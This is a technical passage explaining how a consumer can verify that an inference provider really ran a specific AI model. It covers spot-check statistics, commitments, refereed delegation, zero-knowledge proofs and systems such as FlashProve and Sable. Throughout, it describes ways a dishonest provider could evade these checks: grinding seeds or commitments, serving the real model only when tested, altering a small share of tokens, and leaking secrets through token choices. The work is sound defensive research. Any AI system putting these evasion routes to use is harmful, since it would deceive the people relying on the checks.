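Unlike the rank test, the token check can also reliably detect 8-bit weights, given a few thousand tokens. But the ministry's answers are only a token or two long, so 100 scores would provide at most 200 tokens. A second version of *DiFR*, in which the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations, suits short answers better. The fingerprint detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and it needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, though, it cannot show where the text came from, so the ministry would want both versions.

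Few providers let customers set a seed in a way that a verifier can reproduce. But at a temperature of zero, sampling involves no random draw, so anyone with the weights can run the token check without the provider's help. The researchers audited five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and Silicon Flow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest host could pass this check by serving the real model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero.

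A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once in a year. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues limit this risk by keeping a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when large mismatches occur more often than in honest trials, and it can fall when responses don't contain them. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 200 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as in the honest trials, so each deployment needs its own calibration.

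### How many answers to check

A verifier doesn't need to rerun everything. If a share s of the answers is bad, a randomly chosen answer is good with probability 1 − s, and k of them are all good with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one bad answer is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the answers are bad and the verifier checks 44, the chance of finding no bad answers is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the log, so 44 are enough for ten thousand answers or ten billion.

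To have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad answer, a verifier needs 459 random checks if 1% of the answers are bad, and about 4,600 if 0.1% are. The number of checks grows as 1/s, where s is the fraction of bad answers, whereas the number needed for tests that only compare batches of answers through the API grows roughly as 1/s².

The formula holds only if a check always recognises a bad answer. If a check recognises one with probability d, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − s·d)ᵏ. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured d for a related scheme in which the provider keeps its weights and proves the sampled computations itself. The check flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed in 8 bits. If 10% of answers are bad, you would need 108 checks at the lowest rate for a smaller model and about 3,500 at the lowest rate for 8-bit computation.

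Random checks are still a poor way to catch a few targeted changes. If someone alters five of the ministry's 10,000 scores, 44 checks have about a 2% chance of finding one, and the ministry would have to check about 6,000 to reach 99%. As with test queries, it should mainly check the exporters who would profit from tampering, and add a random sample of the rest.

Recomputing a sample should be affordable. *DiFR* estimates that processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the verifier's work at about 1% of the original work. The saving comes from not generating the answer again, so it is small when the input is a long shipping record and the output is a single number. Rechecking 44 scores would cost the ministry about as much as buying 44 more.

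### Committing to the log before the draw

The provider has to finalize its log before it learns which answers the verifier will check. Otherwise it could serve everything from a cheaper model, wait for the list of 44, and run the real model over those answers to produce the right fingerprints. It would pass the check while paying for only 44 runs of the real model.

A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to a large log with one short value. It hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. To reveal one record out of a million, it sends that record and the 20 hashes that connect it to the root. The ministry's weekly check could then run as follows:

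1. The agency returns the scores with a root that covers every request, answer, seed and fingerprint.
2. The ministry draws 44 requests at random from its own list.
3. The agency reveals those records, and the verifier checks them against the root and against the scores that the ministry received.
4. The verifier reruns the requests and applies the thresholds.

The ministry should draw the sample from its own list of requests, because the agency could leave inconvenient ones out of the log. The ministry should also choose the seeds. Otherwise, an agency that wanted the answer "20" could try seeds until one produced it, and then commit to that seed. If the real model would answer "20" once in a hundred draws, this would take about a hundred tries.

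In VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, the provider commits to its activations before a public random draw picks the positions to check. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider sends a commitment with every answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after the answer arrives.

### Settling a dispute between two hosts

If two organisations run the same model, the consumer can send both the same request and look for disagreements. Refereed delegation can then identify which of them is wrong without rerunning the whole model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for machine learning, mainly for training, where the referee first finds the training step at which the two parties diverged. For a single answer, the referee can begin with the operations inside the model.

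Each host breaks its run into a fixed sequence of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and hashes each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee compares the two hosts' lists and finds the first operation where they differ. If the hosts disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the committed weights or to an earlier output that both accepted. The referee recomputes the operation only if both hosts claim the same operation and inputs but different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

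The guarantee depends on at least one host being honest, in which case the referee will accept that host's answer. If both return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises, and if they return different wrong answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want hosts that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre. Two hosts under the same allied ministry would formally satisfy the protocol but give the consumer little protection.

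Honest hosts' outputs must also match to the last bit, or rounding differences would cause disputes. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip. It made Llama 8B take about twice as long to answer, so with two hosts each answer takes roughly four times as much computing time as an ordinary one. RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one graphics processor per host, which rules out most large commercial models for now.

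### Who could hold a closed model's weights

Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that, besides the weights, a verifier needs the full readable context and the sampling seed to replay an answer, which the customer of a closed API does not have. The context includes the provider's hidden prompts and the ministry's shipping records, so the provider and the ministry both have to trust the verifier. The method in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) does not require the verifier to rerun the model, but it assumes that a trusted party publishes the model.

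An escrow agent, a company that keeps a copy of the weights under a contract with both sides, could recompute the answers. But the agent may be tempted to skip the work. Most providers are honest most of the time, so an agent that approves everything without running the model will almost always be right. Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM to deter this. Each verifier commits to its verdict and its own activations, and must then reveal the activations at randomly chosen positions, which it cannot do reliably without having run the model.

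A government institute may have better security and staff with the right clearances. But an institute in the allied country answers to the same government as the agency that runs the model, so while it could expose a dishonest contractor, the ministry could not rely on it to expose the agency. An institute in a third country, or a verification team with staff from both governments, would be more independent, but the ally would probably be more reluctant to give it the weights.

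A second licensed host could be the other party in refereed delegation and take over if the first one failed. It is also the riskiest place to put a copy of the model, because it has to send text to customers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues studied how a compromised server could leak data by choosing between nearly tied tokens. On one 30-billion-parameter model, their monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 responses. At that rate, leaking the model's 16-bit weights would take about 16 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,400.

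A machine that only checks answers can be isolated much more strictly. It takes in logged records and needs to send out only "pass" or "fail", so 44 checks a week would release 44 bits. Somebody could still steal the copy of the model directly. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the machine in the developer's own building while the ministry's inspectors control the software and the seals, but the ministry would then have to trust the seals.

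For a chatbot that drafts letters, an extra copy of valuable weights is probably not worth the risk. The extra copy is easier to justify for a model that selects which containers inspectors open, because a bribed contractor or a compromised server could do lasting damage without anyone noticing. In that case, the ministry should ask for a check-only machine before it asks for a second host, and insist that the developer deposit every update before using it. Neither measure would reveal a skew that the model learned in training, because the verifier's copy would have the same skew.

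## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Checking an answer by recomputing it requires someone outside the provider to have a copy of the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can keep the only copy. It sends each answer with a proof, which is a file of numbers that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

### The statement

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the computation as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the request, y is the answer, W is the weights, r is the seed for the random draws, and F is an exact description of every calculation the model performs. The provider publishes a commitment C to its weights in advance. For each answer it then proves this statement:

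*The provider has weights W that match C, and F(W, x, r) = y.*

In the ministry's case, x is a shipping record, y is the score of 87, and C is a short value published before the first record arrived. The ministry sees everything in the statement except W.

A proof system for such statements needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the provider follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
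- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept, however it builds the proof with the computing power it could realistically have.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what C, x and y already reveal.

To show that a proof is zero-knowledge, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that does not have the weights but produces exchanges that look just like real ones. It can do this because it picks the verifier's random questions before writing the answers, which a real prover cannot do. Since the simulator produces these exchanges without the weights, real exchanges cannot reveal the weights. Zero knowledge does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's outputs.

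### Committing to the weights

Proof systems use commitments that fix the weights and let the provider later prove that its answer to a narrow question about them is correct. A hash of the weight file would also fix the weights, but a verifier would need the whole file to check anything about them.

Solberg's commitment treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose there are two weights, 3 and 5. They give the line 3 + 5X, which has the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The provider puts these four values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If it changes the 5 to a 6, the values become 3, 9, 15 and 21. Three of the four are different, because two different lines can meet at only one point. In general, when n weights are spread over 2n values, changing any weight changes more than half of the values. Random spot checks of the committed values can therefore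 find even a tiny change to the model.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

The checks use arithmetic in a finite field. Its numbers run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and after every operation you keep only the remainder on division by p. If p is 97, then 50 + 60 = 13. You can also divide by any number except zero. Most of the security of these proofs comes from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero at no more than d points.

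Models normally use floating-point numbers, which do not fit this arithmetic. Honest runs can also differ, so there is no single correct result to prove. Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model. Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a scale that is a power of two. At a scale of 1/64, a weight of 0.83 becomes 53, which stands for 0.828. Sums of integers are exact in any order.

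Those sums also have to stay below p. With p = 97, a true total of 100 and a false total of 3 are the same number modulo 97, so a provider could swap one for the other and pass every check. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433. The longest sums in an ordinary layer have 32,768 products of at most 127 × 127 each, so they total at most about 529 million, well below the prime. Solberg proves a bound like this for every operation in the model.

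The rounding changes the model. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the 16-bit original on a standard text. The two versions had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of that increase came from storing two of the quantities used in attention in 8 bits. Performance on tasks fell less, with the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring at most 1.7 points lower on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

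A provider that wants to prove its answers this way has to serve the integer version, because that is the model the proof covers. The integer version might score a container 86 where the original scores it 87. That difference may be harmless, but test results for the original do not automatically apply to the integer version, so the ministry should ask for tests of the version it will use.

An unusual input may also push an intermediate number in the integer version out of its permitted range, in which case an honest provider has to stop without producing an answer. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke one, though someone who knows the weights could search more cleverly.

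Song objects to integer versions. If the provider serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one, their outputs will sometimes differ, and an honest provider will have no valid proof. Whether a proof exists then depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so even a missing proof leaks information. Song's design keeps the floating-point model and checks randomly chosen operations against a permitted rounding error. It proves a weaker statement, because it accepts an answer as long as the share of bad computation stays below a set threshold.

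### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests whether a claimed matrix product is correct and takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

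Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)

A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)

Cr = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236)

The results agree. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (104, 239) and the check would have failed.

That error adds 1 × r₂ to the second entry, so the check misses it only if r₂ is 0, which has probability 1/p when the verifier draws from the whole field. Any other set of errors has at most the same chance of being missed, because an incorrect row passes only if r satisfies a particular linear equation, and only 1 in p vectors does. For two matrices of 5,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

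The verifier must choose r after the provider has fixed C. A provider who knew that r would be (2, 3) could claim a bottom row of (46, 48), which is wrong in both entries but still gives 46·2 + 48·3 = 236.

### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check needs both matrices, and one of them contains the hidden weights. Proof systems for language models instead use sumcheck, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one value at a random point.

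To turn a matrix product into a sum, the verifier picks a random multiplier for each row and each column of C, multiplies every entry by its row's and column's multipliers, and adds up the results. If C = AB, this total equals a sum of products, one for each column of A and the matching row of B. The provider now only has to prove that sum.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the weights are 2, 5, 3, 6, so the sum is 1·2 + 2·5 + 3·3 + 4·6 = 45. The four positions have the two-bit labels (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula q(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives the input at each position, and w(x₁, x₂) = 2 + x₁ + 3x₂ gives the weight. The protocol depends on the fact that these formulas, known as multilinear extensions, also have values at points outside the list, such as (3, 4).

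1. The provider claims that the sum is 45. It leaves x₁ as a variable X, adds up the terms over x₂, and sends the result, 12 + 17X + 4X².
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 12 and 33. They add up to 45, as they should.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. The polynomial's value there is 12 + 51 + 36 = 99, so the provider now has to prove that the terms with x₁ = 3 add up to 99.
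4. The provider sends the polynomial for x₂, which is 35 + 26X + 3X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 35 and 64, which add up to 99.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 4. The polynomial's value there is 187, so q(3, 4) × w(3, 4) must be 187. It is, because q(3, 4) = 11 and w(3, 4) = 17.

The verifier never added up the four terms. A sum of a million terms would take only 20 rounds, because 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. The verifier needs only one fact about the weights, the value of w at one random point, which the provider can prove from the commitment.

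Suppose the provider claims 46. An honest polynomial in step 1 would give 45 in step 2, so the provider has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 have the same value at no more than two points. Unless the verifier's random number is one of those points, the false polynomial gives a false value, and the provider has to prove another false claim in the next round. In the last round the verifier checks the claim against the true values of q and w, so a claim that is still false fails.

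If the sum has n variables and the polynomials have degree at most d, the chance that a false claim survives is at most

n·d / |F|

where |F| is the number of values the random numbers can take. For a million terms with d = 2, this is 40/|F|. A 31-bit prime would be too small for a proof with about a million random challenges, so Solberg draws these from an extended field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, and the chance falls below one in 10³⁵.

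This bound does not depend on the size of the error. Changing one matrix entry by 1 gives a different polynomial, and two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. In the statistical tests described earlier, by contrast, a small change to the model was much harder to detect than a large one.

### Looking up what polynomials cannot express

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. A model also has steps, such as rounding and exponentials, that no convenient polynomial describes. For those, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also combines sumcheck with these lookups.

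Suppose a table contains 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the provider says that its hidden values 4, 9 and 4 are all in it. The provider counts how often it used each table entry and proves that

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

The left side has one fraction for each hidden value, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If one of the hidden values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no set of counts could produce that fraction from the table. The verifier picks a random Z, and a series of sumchecks shows that both sides add up to the same number. To look up an input u with its output v, the provider first merges them into one number, u + βv, where β is another random number.

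This argument fails if the provider looks up the same wrong value exactly p times, because p copies of any fraction add up to zero in the field. For a 16,384-token answer, Solberg's system performs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so it splits them into groups of about a billion and checks each group's counts separately.

Rounding is the simplest use of a lookup table. To show that 1,234 divided by 16 rounds to 77, the provider looks up 1,234 + 8 − 16 × 77 = 10 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. With 78 the result would be −6, which in the field is p − 6 and is not in the table. Another lookup limits the size of the quotient, because a huge wrong quotient could make the result wrap around p and fall between 0 and 15.

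Three parts of the model need larger tables:

- Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model uses it to decide how much attention to give each earlier token. The integer version subtracts every score from the highest one, looks up the exponential of each difference, adds the results, looks up one divided by that total, and multiplies. The table has no negative inputs, so the provider cannot understate the highest score. Another lookup shows that the "highest score" really is one of the scores.
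- Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The provider proves the sum of their squares by sumcheck, looks up one divided by its square root, multiplies and rounds.
- An activation function bends each number along a fixed curve, so each number needs one lookup in a table of that curve.

The tables themselves seem to have little effect on accuracy. *NANOZK* reports that the tables left the perplexity of a model the size of GPT-2 unchanged, and the two Qwen3 models did not measurably improve when Solberg put a floating-point softmax back into them.

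### From one layer to a whole answer

Each sumcheck on a matrix product ends with two values to confirm. The value of w comes from the commitment to the weights. The value of q describes the layer's input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the provider proves the value with another round of sumchecks and lookups on the previous layer. The proof works backwards from the answer, layer by layer, until it reaches the request. The verifier knows the request, so it can compute the last value itself.

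*NANOZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, which lets several machines work at once. The proofs still have to be linked to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Otherwise, a provider could prove every layer correctly on unrelated inputs.

Solberg's prover runs the model once over the request and the finished answer, as a verifier recomputing the answer would, so it does not have to prove each token's step separately. Gailly and colleagues also certify the finished text. The provider must then prove that each token was chosen correctly. At a temperature of zero, it shows that no other token in the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Solberg's main example, scored higher than the chosen one. At higher temperatures, the draw depends on a seed, which Solberg derives by hashing the request, the commitment, the settings and a random number from the client. A provider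 could still refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes, so clients should count refusals.

The statement must also include the rule for when an answer ends. Otherwise the allied agency could shorten "87" to "8" and still have a valid proof, because the model generated the 8 first.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has had to send a random number in every round. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange by having the provider compute each number itself, as a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. The verifier later repeats the hashes and checks that the numbers match. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check at any time.

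The provider derives each challenge from a hash that includes the message being tested, so it must commit to the message before it can see the challenge. In the Freivalds example, changing the bottom row to (46, 48) would also change r, and the false row would almost certainly fail the check with the new r. The hash must also include the weight commitment, the request and the answer. Otherwise, a provider could choose one of them after seeing the challenges.

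A cheating provider can still keep changing its messages until it gets a lucky challenge. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, the probability that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Qε. Solberg puts ε at 2⁻¹⁰³, counting a puzzle added to make each attempt require more computation. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, the chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

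### Hiding the weights

The steps above prove the statement but do not keep the weights secret. Anyone who sees the values 8 and 13 at X = 1 and X = 2 can recover the line 3 + 5X, and with it both weights. Solberg's current system has this problem. Each proof opens 153 random places in every column of encoded weights, and a client who kept about 19,000 proofs could work out the entire model. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. An ally with a closed model should check that a "proof of inference" is zero-knowledge before sending it to anyone.

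One remedy is to mix random numbers into the commitment. If the provider encodes its two weights as 3 + 5X + sX², where s is secret and random, the value at X = 1 is 8 + s, which could be any number in the field. Opening one value therefore reveals nothing about the weights, but opening a second would. Real commitments contain many random numbers, and proofs gradually use them up. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one commitment in FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, covers about 16 million requests.

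The provider must also disguise the sumcheck messages, because the coefficients in 12 + 17X + 4X² depend on the weights. Before the check begins, the provider commits to a random polynomial of the same shape and states its sum. The verifier (or the hash) then picks a random multiplier, and the sumcheck runs on the random polynomial plus the multiplier times the real one. The messages look random, and the provider cannot use the random polynomial to hide a false claim, because it had to fix that polynomial before it knew the multiplier. Hiding need not add much work to a proof. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports about 3% extra proving work for one tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems.

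Hiding a model's weights does not necessarily hide its architecture. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* that existing methods required the verifier to know the architecture. A developer who considers the number of layers a trade secret needs a proof method that hides it too, which is one of Song's aims.

### What the verifier needs, and where the commitment comes from

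To check the proof behind the 87 under Solberg's design, the ministry would need:

- the commitment to the weights, and a hash of everything else that defines the integer model, such as its tables and scales
- the full text that the model read, including any prompt that the provider added
- the answer
- the settings: temperature, maximum length and the tokens that end an answer
- the random number that the ministry supplied for the seed
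- the proof

A hidden instruction to treat one port as safe would make this check fail, because the ministry would be checking a different text from the one the model received. Some providers will refuse to reveal their prompts. Song's design lets them keep a prompt secret but includes it in the published commitment, so they cannot change the prompt without publishing a new commitment. The ministry would know that the prompt was the same as last month's, but not what it contained.

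The proof depends on having the right commitment. If the allied agency supplied the commitment along with the answers, it could commit to a cheaper model and then validly prove that every score came from that model. It could also choose false tables. Solberg therefore has a separate registry publish both values when the developer releases the model, and accepts neither from the server. For an open-weight model, nobody has to trust the registry, because anyone can recompute its values from the published weights and conversion program.

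With a closed model, someone who has seen the weights has to vouch for the commitment. The developer could sign it, which would protect the ministry from a dishonest contractor or agency but not from a dishonest developer. The institute that tested the model for the ally's evaluation report would be a better choice. It could convert the files it tested to the integer version, compute the commitment from them, and print the value in the report. Because the commitment contains secret random numbers, the institute would have to generate these itself or see them, rather than just copy a value from the developer. It should also check that every weight lies between −127 and 127, since Solberg's soundness argument depends on this, or the developer could prove it once for each release. Every update to the weights needs a new commitment, and the ministry should refuse one backed only by the provider's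 assurance.

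## What inference proofs cost and leave unproved

Until 2026, these proofs were too slow for all but small models or short answers. Solberg reports that zkLLM (2024) took under 15 minutes to prove an inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that zkGPT (2025) took about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Neither time covered a whole answer. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as limited to parts of the computation, such as softmax, and zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token.

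Their own system, DeepProve, proves every token of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and a verifier can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work among several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to agents, programs in which a model calls outside tools and acts on the results. One proof covers the whole transcript and includes evidence that each tool result came from an authenticated run of the tool, so the provider cannot invent a search result to steer the model. Proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript took 0.40 seconds per token. Proving a session with a real coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking that proof took 0.28 seconds.

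Larger models followed within months. The vendor Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. But as of 12 August 2026 it had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not analyse the system's soundness, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a router has substituted another model to save money, or when an attacker has tampered with the reply. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the company calls the work "intermediate progress".

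The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion parameters, and the prover has to work only on those.

One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. Constantin reports that the only previous system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes part of the speed to proving finished requests in batches. A batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, takes 221 to 226 seconds, or a little over nine seconds per request. A request proved on its own takes 58.8 seconds, a figure that *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method, uses for comparison. Batching reduces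 the proving time per request, but customers will get their answers minutes before the proofs.

The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song notes that the baseline is the time to read a text in a single pass. Generating text one token at a time is slower, so proving a long reply would take a smaller multiple of the GPU time used to generate it. Even so, a provider that wanted to prove everything would need many more chips for proving than for answering customers.

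Each proof is 18.78 MB and relies on hash functions. Anthropic says it offers post-quantum security. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a graphics processor. The prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and each commitment covers about 16 million requests. A service handling a million requests an hour would reach that limit in less than a day, and its customers would then need evidence that the new commitment contains the same weights.

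The team used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to help build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, they wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checked proofs show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The everyday verifier, written in C++, gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof.

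The Lean proofs do not cover everything. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The prover is not formally verified, and a bug in it could leak information about the weights, which is a concern for the provider. Such a bug could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so the consumer has more reason to worry about bugs in the verifier.

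FlashProve also proves only a narrow statement. The text can be at most 1,024 tokens long, and by default a proof covers only one token, the model's highest-scoring choice after that text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that does not require each one to be the top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

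Those limits matter less to the ministry than to a chatbot's users. If a risk score is a single token and the shipping record fits in the window, the default proof covers the whole answer. A score that takes two tokens would need two proofs or the looser setting.

### Sable

Solberg's *Sable* proves more about each answer but does not hide the weights. It covers every generated token, the random draws and the rule for ending the reply. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, attention accounts for about half of the work because the work it requires grows with the square of the length.

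| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters, all used for every token |
| Context | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens in the main test, up to 16,384 |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 59 seconds for one request, about 224 for 24 | 92.5 seconds for one request, 253 for four |
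| Overhead | 70 to 95 times vLLM | 41 to 50 times Solberg's own integer engine |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB |
| Verification time | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
| What it proves | By default, one top-scoring token | The whole reply, including sampling and length |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are measured against different baselines, and a slow serving engine makes proving overhead look small, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. Solberg compares proving time per token and active parameter, which is fairer. On that measure, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, and 6 to 11 times less time than Sable does on a mixture of experts.

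Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. To make Sable suitable for closed models, Solberg proposes adding a second proof, which would show that the verifier would have accepted the first. The second proof could be much smaller and could hide the weights, but only parts of it exist so far.

Overheads may keep falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

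### Proving part of the computation

A provider can also save work by proving only some of the operations behind an answer. In Song's *FlashProve-Next*, the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model, records its intermediate values, and commits to them after the reply. It then proves only the operations that a hash selects at random.

The provider could keep changing its commitment until the draw misses its bad operations. Song assumes the provider can make 2⁶⁴ attempts, and wants its overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Each attempt must therefore succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half of the computation is bad, each check has an even chance of missing it, so 104 checks are just enough. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in all. If the random numbers come from outside the provider, Song accepts weaker limits on attempts and error, and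 153 checks are enough.

These numbers apply when at least half of the computation is bad, and the design guarantees nothing below that threshold. According to Song, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and its proofs would still pass. A consumer can ask for a stricter threshold, but guarding against a bad share of 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work.

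Song chose 50% because the usual ways of saving money make much more than half of the computation bad. If the provider sends a request to a cheaper model, all of the computation is bad. When Song quantised every matrix multiplication, the bad share was 68% or 100%, depending on how the system counted errors that pass from one operation to another. Song describes one contrived exception. A provider that blanks out its record of the earlier text partway through the model could skip about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers.

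Song's threshold is a poor fit for the ministry's problem. If the model writes 500 tokens of analysis before it gives the score, someone who changes only the score replaces 0.2% of the tokens, far below any threshold Song considers. Song states that the design does not protect against small changes to the output.

The prototype also still needs a lot of GPU time. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B with 153 checks took 450 seconds, about twice as long as FlashProve takes for 24 requests to a model more than 600 times larger. Verifying an 8 MiB proof takes only about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet shown that the version that took 450 seconds is zero-knowledge.

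*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model into chunks of roughly half a layer each. The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the chunks that handle the request and the answer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all 47.

Another test of the method used Llama-2-70B, which has 163 chunks. The prover ran on ordinary processors with 2 TB of memory and proved five chunks in 21 minutes. Two of the five were compulsory, and the other three were sampled from the remaining 161, so the proof had a 1.9% chance of covering a single bad chunk among those 161. An auditor would need 160 separate audits to have a 95% chance of finding the same fault. Sampling 20 chunks instead of three would raise the chance of finding it in a single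 audit to 12%.

The odds are low because this design doesn't spread an error the way a weight commitment does, so a single bad chunk is still only one of 161. A provider who makes up the values at one boundary corrupts the chunk on each side of it, and can reduce that to one chunk by recomputing everything that follows.

The random draw also has to come from outside the provider. Lim and Yong found that a provider who derives the draw from its own commitment can try a new commitment every 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Even if each draw had a 95% chance of catching the fault, the provider would need only about 20 tries on average, or a quarter of a second, to get a draw that misses it. They therefore want a separate service to record one commitment per request before anyone makes the draw.

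*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further. The provider puts all its intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the checks detected several methods of faking the intermediate values. But each check gives much weaker assurance than a full proof, and the researchers recommend the method where consumers send many queries and providers caught cheating are penalized.

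### Proving only the audited answers

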